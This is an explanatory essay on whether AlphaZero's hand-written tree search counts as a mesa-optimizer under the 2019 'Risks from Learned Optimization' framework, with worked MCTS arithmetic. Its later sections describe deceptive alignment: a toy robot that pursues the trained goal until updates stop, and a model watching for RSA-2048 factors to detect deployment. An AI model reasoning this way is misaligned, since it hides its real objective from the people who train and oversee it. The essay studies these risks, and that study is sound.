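# Why hand-coded search like AlphaZero's tree search does not count as mesa-optimization

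## How AlphaZero searches, and what mesa-optimization means

In machine learning safety research, mesa-optimization means that training produces a model that itself runs a search. The model goes through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well on some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They worried that the objective inside such a model could differ from the one its programmers trained it on.

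AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Before every move, it searches through possible continuations of the game. Hubinger and colleagues do not think this search makes AlphaZero a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote it. Whether that distinction is sensible depends on which parts of the program search and which parts training shaped.

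### One network, two outputs

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search that calls it. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as a function (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the board position and θ is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The policy head outputs p, which gives a probability for each move. In chess, p covers 4,672 conceivable moves; the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value head outputs v, a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that predicts the game's result for the player whose turn it is.

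The network can play chess alone if the move with the highest probability is always chosen, but it is far weaker than the full program. AlphaZero feeds both of the network's outputs into Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones more. The name "Monte Carlo" is left over from older programs, which judged a position by playing quick simulated games from it to the end, whereas AlphaZero uses the value head's estimate.

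The search also needs the rules of the game, which the programmers supplied. The program uses them to work out which position follows from a move, detect the end of a game, and score it.

AlphaZero searches selectively. Silver and colleagues report that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

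### One simulation, step by step

The search tree starts as a single root node, the current board position. Further nodes are positions that could follow, and the edges between them are moves. Each edge stores a prior probability P, a visit count n and a mean value Q. The program then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move during AlphaZero's training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the steps for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose search AlphaZero reused.

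A simulation begins with *selection*. At the root, the program scores every legal move and follows the highest-scoring one. It repeats this at each position that follows until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree.

*Expansion* adds that position to the tree, with one edge for each legal move. The new edges begin with n = 0 and Q = 0.

*Evaluation* is the only step that uses the network, which runs once on the new position. The policy head's probabilities become the priors on the new edges, and the value head's output v becomes the estimate of how good the position is. If the game has already ended at that position, the program skips the network and uses the result determined by the rules.

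In the *backup*, the program retraces its path to the root. At every edge, it adds one to the visit count n and updates the running average Q with the new estimate v, using Q ← Q + (v − Q)/n. The sign of v flips at each level because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

When the simulations finish, AlphaZero chooses its move using only the visit counts at the root. In a match it plays the most visited move, and in training games it picks a move at random with probability proportional to its count. The mean values influence the choice only through their effect on the visit counts.

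### The selection rule, worked through for two moves

Everything turns on the score that the selection step uses. For a move a in a given position it is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value from earlier simulations that took move a. P(a) is the policy head's prior probability for that move, n(a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N is the number of visits to the position. The constant c sets the weight of the right-hand term.

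That term is an exploration bonus. It starts in proportion to the prior and shrinks with each visit to the move. While the program visits other moves, N rises and the bonus slowly recovers. Early visits therefore go mostly to moves with high priors from the policy head, and in the long run visits go mostly to moves with high values.

An untried move has no average yet, so AlphaZero sets its Q to 0, the value of a draw, according to the *Alphazero Primer* in the documentation of Lc0, an open-source chess engine built on the same algorithm. The primer defines N as the total number of visits to the parent position, as does *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). The AlphaGo Zero paper instead adds up the visits to the moves from that position, which makes N smaller by one.

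Suppose a position has only two legal moves, A and B. The policy head gives A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3, but the value head gives 0.1 for every simulation through A and 0.4 for every simulation through B. In a real search these values would change as the tree grew deeper, but we hold them fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. We set c to 1, and N starts at 1 because the program has already visited the root once to obtain the priors.

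| Simulation | N | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken | Visits so far, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.595 | 0.424 | A | 2–0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.504 | 0.520 | B | 2–1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.567 | 0.700 | B | 2–2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.622 | 0.624 | B | 2–3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.672 | 0.584 | A | 3–3 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.563 | 0.598 | B | 3–4 |

B gets its first visit in the third simulation, before the program has an estimate of its value, because two visits have reduced A's bonus. That visit returns the value of 0.4, which raises B's score sharply. The scores are nearly tied at the fifth simulation, and the sixth goes back to A. After seven simulations B leads by 4 visits to 3. In a match the program would play B, although the network's prior favored A by more than two to one.

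### How training works

AlphaZero's weights start out random. The program plays games against itself, running a search before every move, and records two training targets for each position. The first, π, is the share of visits that each move received at the root, here 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B. The second, z, is the final result of the game, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program can record π as soon as the search ends, but it can't record z until the game is over.

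Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. This is the standard training procedure for neural networks: it computes, for each weight, which small change would reduce a measure of error called the loss, and makes that change. AlphaZero's loss is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value head's prediction. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's visit shares and the policy head's probabilities, which is smallest when the two agree. The third is a mild penalty, scaled by a constant k, that keeps the weights from growing large.

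In the two-move example, the policy head gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, so the cross-entropy is about 0.84. Probabilities of 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B would lower it to about 0.68, the minimum for that target. Training therefore shifts probability from A to B. The policy head learns to match the search's visit counts, while the value head learns to predict the game's result.

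The search then uses the updated network to play the next games. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the policy as chasing a moving target, because it is trained to choose directly what the compute-intensive search would have chosen, and the search gets stronger as the policy improves. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million games and 700,000 steps of gradient descent, each on a batch of 4,096 positions.

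### What gradient descent changes and what it never touches

Gradient descent changes only θ, which includes the weights of both heads and the layers they share. It does not change the selection rule, the procedure for expanding the tree, the averaging in the backup, the number of simulations, the rule for turning visit counts into a move, or the rules of the game.

The weights affect every search, because P comes from the policy head and Q is an average of the value head's outputs (and the results of any finished games the search reaches). The search in turn affects the weights, because its visit counts serve as the training target. But the visit counts enter the loss as fixed numbers, so gradient descent cannot change the procedure that generated them.

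The AlphaGo Zero team used Gaussian process optimisation, an automatic method for finding good settings, to help choose a few constants in the search, such as c. They picked the values that gave the strongest self-play. AlphaZero reused those settings for all three games, except that its programmers scaled some random noise to the usual number of legal moves. The tuning method was not gradient descent, and it could change the values of the constants but not the search procedure that used them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints code for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, in which c is a short formula with two typed-in numbers. Its value starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

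Developers can also change the network and the search separately. Silver and colleagues used the same search for Go, chess and shogi but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Lc0's developers have replaced the network's original architecture with a transformer and kept the search loop. To give untried moves a starting value other than zero, they edited the search code by hand.

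### Why the tree search is an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, so behavior alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for anything. The optimizer in that case is the person who searched through possible designs and found one that works.

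AlphaZero's tree search seems to meet the definition of an optimizer easily, since it searches through moves and continuations and stores a score for each. It is less clear what the procedure as a whole maximizes, because the selection rule adds a hand-designed bonus to a value, and the program then plays the most visited move, which may not have the highest value.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, supplied an answer. Let y be any way of dividing probability among the moves. They showed that the search's visit shares approximate the y that maximizes

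Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the expected value of choosing a move according to y. The second is a penalty for departing from the policy head's prior P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when y equals P, and it grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any move a with P(a) > 0. The weight λ equals c√N/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves and N is the total number of visits to them. As the search goes on, λ falls roughly like 1/√N, so the prior matters less relative to the values.

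Frankston and Howard (2026) give a short derivation in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. When a little more probability goes to move a, the objective rises at a rate of Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a), apart from a constant that is the same for every move. If we replace y with the visit shares and ignore the "1 +" in the selection rule, this is exactly the score that the search computes. At the best y, all the scores must be equal, because otherwise shifting probability from a low-scoring move to a high-scoring one would raise the objective. The search makes this shift one visit at a time by sending each new visit to the move with the highest score, which lowers that score and brings it closer to the others.

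The two-move example shows how close the approximation can be. After seven simulations, λ is √7/9, or about 0.29, and the exact optimum gives A about 0.45 and B about 0.55. Grill and colleagues add one visit to each move's count to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the visit shares 4/9 for A and 5/9 for B, or about 0.44 and 0.56. Expected value alone would have put all the probability on B, and the prior alone would have put 0.7 on A. After 800 simulations with the values still fixed, the optimum would give B about 0.92.

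Experiments support this result. If visit counts roughly approximate the exact optimum, replacing them with the optimum should help most when there are few visits. Grill and colleagues tested this with a scaled-down MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has up to 18 actions. The exact version did much better with 5 simulations per step, and the two versions performed comparably from about 24 simulations upward. Frankston and Howard built a search that computes the optimum at every node, without the adaptive selection rule. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained with this search matched those trained with ordinary MCTS in about a third of the time.

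The mathematics describes the search's individual steps as well as its output. Grill and colleagues proved that, with the current values and λ held fixed, each selection picks the move whose extra visit would raise the objective fastest. The program is therefore hill-climbing as it runs, unlike a bottle cap, and its output doesn't just happen to lie near a maximum.

AlphaZero's search fits the definition's requirement of an "explicitly represented" objective, although no line of its code contains the penalty term and its programmers wrote the selection rule before anyone derived the penalized objective from it. The program stores Q, its running estimate of the game's result, for every move in the tree and uses that estimate to guide the search. One can treat Q as the explicit objective and the penalty as a description of how cautiously the search pursues it. Hubinger and colleagues concede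 that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, but MCTS is not a doubtful case because they name planning algorithms among their first examples.

### Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and their objectives

Gradient descent is also an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the process that selects a model's parameters the *base optimizer*, and the criterion it uses the *base objective*. The computation the model performs with the selected parameters is the *learned algorithm*.

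Most learned algorithms are presumably not optimizers. An image classifier has low error because training tuned it that way, and it need not search for anything when it sees a picture. But a network could in principle implement a planning procedure that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. If the base optimizer finds a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, that algorithm is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above). The word refers to the network as a whole running this kind of algorithm, not to a small agent that has formed inside it.

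A mesa-optimizer's *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to select its outputs. Unlike the base objective, which programmers write down, the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer happened to find that led to good performance during training.

In AlphaZero, the base optimizer is gradient descent, the base objective is the loss given above, and the learned algorithm is what the trained network computes when the search passes it a position. The tree search is also an optimizer, but it is not a mesa-optimizer because people wrote it and gradient descent did not find it.

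Hubinger and colleagues use a maze example to show how two objectives can diverge. Suppose programmers train an agent to navigate mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish between agents with these two objectives. If the agent is later placed in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, or it may use the navigation skills it learned in training to reach a red object.

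*Inner alignment* is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and the agent that goes for red objects lacks it. *Outer alignment* is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. If they wanted the agent to leave the maze but rewarded it for reaching any door, including doors that open onto cupboards, they chose the wrong base objective. An agent with perfect inner alignment could then enter a cupboard instead of leaving the maze.

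The maze agent has a mesa-objective only if it searches, for instance by comparing routes and choosing the one that ends at something red. A network that had only learned to turn toward red would fail in the same mazes, but it would not be a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition. Watching an agent move through a maze might not be enough to tell which kind it is.

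## What the framework's authors say about hand-coded search

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines "mesa-optimizer" and contrasts built-in search with learned search in several places, but leaves readers to infer that AlphaZero is not a mesa-optimizer. A co-author later said this explicitly in an online comment. One passage in the paper seems to contradict it.

### From the definition to the comment

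Hubinger and colleagues write that mesa-optimization occurs when a base optimizer "finds a model that is itself an optimizer". The word "finds" means that the optimizer comes from training. Their glossary defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, and learned algorithms as the ones a base optimizer searches through. The glossary has no entry for hard-coded optimization, so the answer for AlphaZero has to come from the body of the paper.

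The introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates what an optimizing neural network might look like with TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent whose designers built in a tree search. The paper calls TreeQN an optimizer "by design" and then imagines a similar algorithm being learned by a DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates each action's long-run reward and has no built-in search. Its second example is Universal Planning Networks, whose designers built in gradient descent as the planning method. The paper says other research makes it possible that training could produce such an agent entirely, including its internal optimization steps. The authors would have little reason to imagine learned versions if they thought the designed ones already qualified as mesa-optimizers. This is only an inference, since the paper never says that TreeQN fails to qualify.

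"Risks from Learned Optimization" says in section 2.1 that optimization can happen at two levels: the base optimizer can select a finely tuned algorithm, or the algorithm can search for good actions when it runs. For many models of the time, the paper considers it better to leave most of the work to the base optimizer, but it names Go, chess and shogi as problems where this does not scale. The best programs for these games "involve explicitly making an optimizer", namely a hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search with learned heuristics. A DQN that plays chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, and training would then have produced a mesa-optimizer. The paper uses that term only for the DQN, although both systems would search.

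A small model in the same section depends on this contrast. Suppose the base optimizer can apply P bits of optimization in total, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and suppose the environment has N instances that each need a different policy. Finding a learned algorithm that applies x bits of its own to every instance costs the base optimizer f(x) bits. It spreads the rest over the N instances, so each instance receives

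(P − f(x))/N + x

If P = 10,000 and N = 100, each instance receives 100 bits without any search at runtime. If training uses 2,000 bits to find a search that supplies 50, each instance receives 80 + 50 = 130. The authors do not work out the case where programmers write that search themselves, but under the formula the base optimizer would use no bits to find it, and each instance would receive 100 + 50 = 150. The term f(x) is the number of bits training uses to find a search, and AlphaZero's training used none to find its tree search because programmers wrote it.

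Section 2.2 of "Risks from Learned Optimization" lists features of a training setup that make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. One is hard-coded optimization, in which programmers supply the optimization algorithm and the learned algorithm provides "only the objective function". The paper's example is hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, which the authors expect to reduce the benefit of a mesa-optimizer. This is the paper's best evidence for the exclusion, because it would make little sense to say that hard-coded search makes mesa-optimizers less likely if that search were itself a mesa-optimizer. The passage also treats the learned algorithm and the search as separate components.

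The authors also published the paper as a series of forum posts. Replying to a reader's question there, one author wrote that systems with hard-coded optimization "aren't mesa-optimizers", and that the authors were interested in learned algorithms that optimize internally.

Read literally, this comment is too broad, since a system with a hand-written search could also contain a network that searches. Hubinger was more careful in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He described AlphaZero and its successor MuZero as explicitly searching over a learned objective, and added that "you might also have mesa-optimization going on inside" the individual networks. The tree search is therefore excluded, but the network's own computation could still involve mesa-optimization.

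### How firm the requirement is

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked under one of the posts whether the optimization algorithm has to be learned, or only the objective. Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, replied in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. He explained what programmers gain by writing the search themselves and did not offer to change the definition.

In a footnote to that answer, Mikulik would also count some learned optimizers as hard-coded, at least for the purposes of that discussion, if the programmers built the architecture around learning to optimize and kept track of the objective. The example is a 2016 method by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which trains one network to tune another. Hubinger and colleagues also set such systems aside, but they call this meta-optimization, because optimizing is the task the programmers assigned. A mesa-optimizer has some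 other task, such as playing chess, and optimizes because this helps with that task.

An optimizer therefore does not count as a mesa-optimizer just because it is learned. It can count even if programmers wanted it, because the definition depends on whether they wrote the optimization procedure themselves. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes work on recurrent networks that learn new tasks as they run as the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The researchers trained those networks on many different environments because they hoped an internal learning procedure would appear, but they did not write that procedure.

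The authors have been less strict about the other half of the definition, the requirement of search. Mikulik admits to often using "mesa-optimiser" for any learned system that has goals of its own, whether or not it searches, and calls this "sinful", strictly speaking. That usage would include more kinds of learned algorithm, but it would still exclude hand-coded search, which is not learned.

### The exclusion as an argument

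The passages add up to a short argument:

1. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is an optimizer.
2. In AlphaZero, training selects only the network's weights.
3. Those weights do not carry out the tree search.

So AlphaZero's tree search does not make it a mesa-optimizer.

The first premise is the glossary's definition. The second and third are true of the program, since gradient descent changes only θ and the same search would run with any weights. But the conclusion follows only if "the learned algorithm" means what the weights compute, and a reader could take it to mean the whole program that plays chess.

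On this whole-program reading, each setting of θ gives a different chess player, and gradient descent in effect selects among these players. Every player runs a tree search, so every one is an optimizer. Because the selected player is also a learned algorithm, AlphaZero counts as a mesa-optimizer, which reverses the earlier verdict on the same program. Its mesa-objective would be Q, the running estimate of the game's result.

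"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives some support to the reading that the search is part of the learned algorithm. In a diagram caption, Hubinger and colleagues write that the learned algorithm "directly takes actions based on its input". When the full AlphaZero program plays, the search chooses the moves, not the network. In section 2.1, they also place the optimization done by hard-coded tree search "on the level of the learned algorithm", as if the search were part of it.

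I think the network reading is nonetheless the better one.

A base optimizer searches through the algorithms that its objective scores, and AlphaZero's loss scores the network's outputs p and v. The visit counts and the game's result enter the loss only as fixed targets. The view that training searches over the whole program, including the tree search, would have a stronger case if training played complete programs against each other and kept the winners. In deep learning, Hubinger and colleagues also use "mesa-optimizer" to refer to the neural network itself, and AlphaZero's search loop is not part of its network.

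The whole-program reading also awkwardly implies that AlphaZero was a mesa-optimizer before training began, because the search runs even with random weights. Gradient descent would have produced an optimizer whatever weights it reached.

Mikulik once asked whether a policy consisting of a bag of heuristics would count as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger, posting as evhub, replied that it probably would not, but that it would if the heuristics guided a planning process. Because the question was about a policy that training had produced, Hubinger presumably meant a planning process that training had also produced. AlphaZero's learned policy and value heads guide a planning process, but programmers wrote that process by hand, so the reply probably does not support the whole-program reading.

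### Could the programmers be the base optimizer?

The answer can also change if "base optimizer" covers more than gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues define a base optimizer in their glossary as an optimizer that searches through algorithms according to some objective, and they call the designer of a bottle cap an optimizer. DeepMind's programmers arguably searched through algorithms in this way when they settled on Monte Carlo tree search. If programmers can be base optimizers, then a base optimizer found AlphaZero's tree search.

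On AXRP, Filan in passing called a hand-written maze program a mesa-optimizer because he had done some optimization to come up with it. The program's variable names were misleading. Its "utility" was the length of a path, but its "maximizer" was a function that minimizes, so the program found the shortest path. Filan asked what the program's mesa-objective was. Hubinger answered that it was the negative of the named utility, and did not object to calling the program a mesa-optimizer. This is weak evidence about the definition, because Filan had introduced the example as "a bit of a troll question" and the two were discussing how to read an objective off a program, not whether a hand-written program can be a mesa-optimizer.

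Hubinger and colleagues mostly rule out counting the programmers as the base optimizer. They write that programmers do not specify the mesa-objective directly. They generally picture the base optimizer as a simple optimization algorithm, not as an intelligent agent that chooses to create a subagent, though they add that some of their points apply even to such an agent. They also accept base optimizers other than gradient descent, such as biological evolution, which produced human brains. Excluding hand-coded search therefore relies on a convention about which optimizer is the base. The convention is natural in machine learning because training is a separate process that starts after the programmers have written their code.

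### Being an optimizer and containing one

The comment that "those aren't mesa-optimizers" comes from an exchange about a different problem. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a system able to reason about optimization, for instance to predict people, could reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. A reader pointed out that such a policy would use the machinery both to predict other agents and to plan toward its own objective, so the policy would decide how to use the machinery rather than be the machinery. The author replied that all of this would be learned, unlike in hard-coded systems. The reader answered that learning was not the issue, because the learned policy would contain an optimizer, while the definition seemed to require it to be one.

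The authors prefer to say that a network "is" an optimizer because they want to describe the network as a whole. One of them explained that the alternative name "inner optimizer" had led readers to imagine several subsystems emerging inside a network, each optimizing separately. On the AXRP podcast, Filan asked whether a person who makes a plan for the year, decides to play Go, and then plans moves is an optimizer inside an optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because a person who reuses the same machinery is "just one optimizer" with different aims at different times.

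*Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* leans toward the opposite view. Its author observes that intelligent systems optimize locally, for particular tasks, and wonders whether it would make more sense to model a learned system as containing several mesa-optimizers. The author mainly worries that readers might then picture these optimizers competing for influence, when the learned algorithm actually optimizes for one local objective after another.

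Whether a mesa-optimizer "is" a learned optimizer or "contains" one affects how well the exclusion of AlphaZero holds up. With "is", someone can call the whole program learned because of its network and an optimizer because of its search, so different parts satisfy the two halves of the definition. With "contains", a single part must be both learned and an optimizer. The tree search optimizes but was written by hand, and the learned network does not carry it out, so neither the network nor the whole program qualifies unless the network runs a search of its own. The "contains" wording therefore supports the authors' verdict better than their own wording does, although it suggests the image of subagents that they wanted to avoid.

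### A "mesa-objective" in a hard-coded system

In section 3.3, Hubinger and colleagues return to hard-coded optimization, this time as a way to prevent some kinds of *pseudo-alignment*. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They write that hard-coding could help because it "may allow one to directly specify or train the mesa-objective". Their example combines a model that learns to predict the base objective with a powerful hand-written optimization algorithm. They refer to a "mesa-optimizer" in this system that learns to predict the base reward.

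By the paper's definition, this system need not have a mesa-optimizer, because its learned part makes predictions and its search is not learned. The authors also talk of specifying the mesa-objective directly, which is odd because they say elsewhere that programmers cannot do this. The example closely resembles AlphaZero, which has a learned value head and hand-written search, so the vocabulary of section 3.3 would imply that AlphaZero has a mesa-objective.

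A strict reader will attribute this to careless wording. In this passage alone, "mesa-objective" would mean whatever objective the system's internal search pursues, no matter who wrote the search. The authors would be advising programmers to avoid a mesa-optimizer by building a system whose objective they can train directly. This reading fits section 2.2, the contrast with the chess-playing DQN, and the later comment.

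According to section 2.2, hard-coded tree search makes mesa-optimizers less useful. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the passage, on which a system has a mesa-objective whenever it searches for something it has learned to value, because AlphaZero would then qualify. The literal reading does not fit section 3.3 especially well either. It requires the whole system to be the mesa-optimizer, but in that section only one component, the predictive model, learns to predict the reward.

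The authors probably intended the strict reading, but the problem with the wording goes beyond one term. They warn that hard-coding the search does not guarantee "robust alignment", because a learned model of the base objective may still be wrong on inputs unlike the training data. But they define robust alignment and pseudo-alignment only for mesa-optimizers. A hand-written search can evidently pursue a learned objective that is wrong in much the same way as a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer's, and the paper has no separate name for that case.

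## Reasons for requiring that the search be learned

If a hand-written search can pursue a wrong objective in much the same way as a mesa-optimizer, excluding it from the definition needs a better justification than the wording of a glossary. Hubinger and colleagues never defend the exclusion at length, but their paper and the discussions around it contain five arguments for it, some much stronger than others.

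### Surprise

The first safety problem in the paper is unintended optimization, in which a system ends up running a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended. Hubinger and colleagues fear that such a system would take extreme actions, far outside its intended job, to score highly on its mesa-objective.

Programmers can hardly be surprised to find an optimizer in their system if they wrote it themselves. DeepMind's programmers knew that AlphaZero would search before every move. They chose the number of simulations and could have removed the search by deleting its code. They also fixed what it searches through, so it can only return a legal move, however hard it optimizes. If the term "mesa-optimization" is meant to warn about optimizers that nobody planned, it should exclude AlphaZero's tree search.

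Unplanned optimizers are a worry even when the mesa-objective matches the base objective. A base objective is often an imperfect measure of what people want, and a model that doesn't search may never optimize that measure hard enough for the imperfection to matter. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that it may sometimes be best to have no mesa-optimizer. Training would optimize strongly within a limited domain, and the finished model would do little or no optimization.

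However, some researchers train for an inner optimizer on purpose. The recurrent networks that the 2019 paper places closest to mesa-optimization came from teams that hoped for an inner learning procedure. One team, Wang and colleagues, argued that its network must have one because it coped with extremely varied environments without retraining.

One can answer that these researchers expected some inner procedure without knowing which one they would get. They had to infer from behavior that it existed, and Hubinger said on AXRP that nobody could really tell whether such a network searches. AlphaZero's programmers, by contrast, knew every step of its search. With this answer the argument holds, but it now depends on what programmers know instead of what they intended, and knowledge comes in degrees. Surprise also covers only half of the paper's concern, since inner alignment can fail even when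 programmers are happy for training to produce an optimizer.

### Access to the objective

Programmers' knowledge of the system matters most when it concerns the objective. In a reply to Shah, Mikulik wrote that hand-coding the search gives programmers more control over the learned objective, provided that the parts of the system learn what they are supposed to and no further optimizer appears. Programmers can train the objective directly toward a goal of their choice, or force it to take a certain form. A learned optimizer is more opaque. Mikulik gave the example of a mesa-optimizer built on an enormous LSTM, a type of recurrent network, in which it would be hard to tell which weights represent the objective.

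This puzzle does not arise in AlphaZero, because the objective enters the search through the value head, which training fits directly to game results. A programmer can read the value head's output, v, for any position and compare it with the game's result, or swap in a different value head without changing the search.

Direct training also changes what the base optimizer selects for. Hubinger and colleagues describe the case of a learned search with two nested maximizations:

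θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

A policy π is a way of choosing actions. In the first line, the base optimizer picks the weights θ whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the second line, the model follows whichever policy scores best on the mesa-objective encoded in θ, assuming its search is perfect. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line, so the base optimizer evaluates it only by the behavior it produces.

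This leaves room for errors that a more direct test would catch. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values lamplight will press the button equally often, so training cannot distinguish them by their behavior. The data could still distinguish them because the reward arrives with the light rather than the press, and a component that had to predict the reward would need to get that delay right.

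In another example, a cleaning robot has the objective of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence, and it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well because of this mistake, so training does not push against either the belief or the objective. Training a component to predict the base reward avoids this problem. Hubinger and colleagues explain that the base optimizer then selects for good predictions even where a bad prediction would have led to a good policy. AlphaZero's value head benefits in the same way, though it can still be wrong about positions unlike those in its training data.

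However, someone can know where an objective enters a search without understanding the objective. The value head gives the search a single number, and the weights that produce it are hard to read, like those of other large networks. Hand-written code can also mislead. Filan's maze program had a "maximizer" that minimized, and Hubinger commented that someone who could see the variable names but not the implementation would get the objective wrong.

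Good enough tools could also close the gap by giving the LSTM's programmers much the same access to its objective as AlphaZero's programmers have. On AXRP, Hubinger was optimistic that researchers would eventually find and extract the objectives of trained networks, even though a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts and an objective might be spread across many neurons.

Until then, somebody has to do that work for every learned search and may get it wrong, whereas AlphaZero's source code contains the answer. Filan's bug is obvious to anyone who reads both functions. The access argument therefore gives programmers a good reason to prefer hand-coded search. It is a weaker reason for the definition to require that the search be learned, because better tools would gradually remove the advantage.

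### Reuse and deceptive alignment

A model may also come to use a learned search for tasks other than the one that made the search useful in training. For example, it might plan its own actions with the same search it uses to predict what people will do. When the whole model is learned, no programmer has decided what its search can be used for.

In AlphaZero's code, the search calls the network, but the network cannot start a search or direct one to another subject. The network also keeps no memory from one position to the next.

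The most worrying way a model could use its own search is what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer has an objective that differs from the base objective. It has worked out what the base objective is and performs well on it during training so that training will not change the mesa-optimizer's own objective. Once it no longer expects training to modify it, it can pursue its own objective openly.

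Their toy example is a robot on a 3 × 3 grid that runs for five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the robot only after each of the first two episodes. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two, training leaves it alone and it reaches B in the remaining three. A robot that knows the setup and plans across all five episodes will therefore go to A until training is over.

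The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The mesa-optimizer's objective extends across parameter updates, as the robot's does.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

AlphaZero's tree search meets none of these conditions. Q estimates the result of the current game, so the search places no value on later games or on later versions of the weights. The tree contains only positions that the rules allow, and none of them represents the end of training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how a model might meet the second condition with an imagined agent that forecasts technology stocks. The agent receives data about current AI because this improves its forecasts, and it could use the same data to learn about its own situation.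 AlphaZero has no such data because it receives only the state of a game.

On AXRP, Hubinger gave a more fanciful example, which he credited to Christiano. A deceptive model could watch for the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody could factor it at the time. If the factors appeared in its input, the model could conclude that it was probably no longer in training. The model could easily check the factors, but the programmers could not produce them to test it. The example assumes a model that can reason about its own circumstances as well as its task, which AlphaZero's search cannot do.

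Gradient descent can also alter a learned search, but it cannot rewrite AlphaZero's hand-coded one. Suppose a deceptive model pursues its own objective too early and scores badly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the resulting update might improve the model's planning until it stops making detectable mistakes, rather than correct its objective.

Yet most of this protection comes from the design of AlphaZero's search rather than from its being hand-coded. Suppose its programmers had given the same tree search a learned model of the world instead of the rules of chess, and a learned value function that accounted for outcomes beyond the next update. If the world model covered the training process, the search could find the plan "go to A twice, then to B" as readily as a learned search could. A comment under Alex Flint's essay *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information* similarly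 argues that even if builders understand every part of a general AI when it starts, reading a book makes it a different and smarter system, closer to something that a black-box search discovered. Conversely, a learned search could be quite narrow. For example, a network might learn to look ahead in chess but be unable to use that ability for anything else.

A defender of the exclusion can reply that programmers can check a hand-written search for the three conditions by reading what it receives as input, how far ahead its values reach and which parts of the program call it. For a learned search, checking each of these is a research problem. This reply is fair, but it repeats the access argument. AlphaZero's tree search cannot plan deceptively because it covers only a board game.

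### Explaining why there is a search at all

Hubinger and colleagues organized their paper around two questions, when learned algorithms will be optimizers and what objectives those optimizers will have. Hand-coded search doesn't help answer the first question. AlphaZero searches because its programmers expected tree search to work well in board games, and gradient descent doesn't help explain why it searches.

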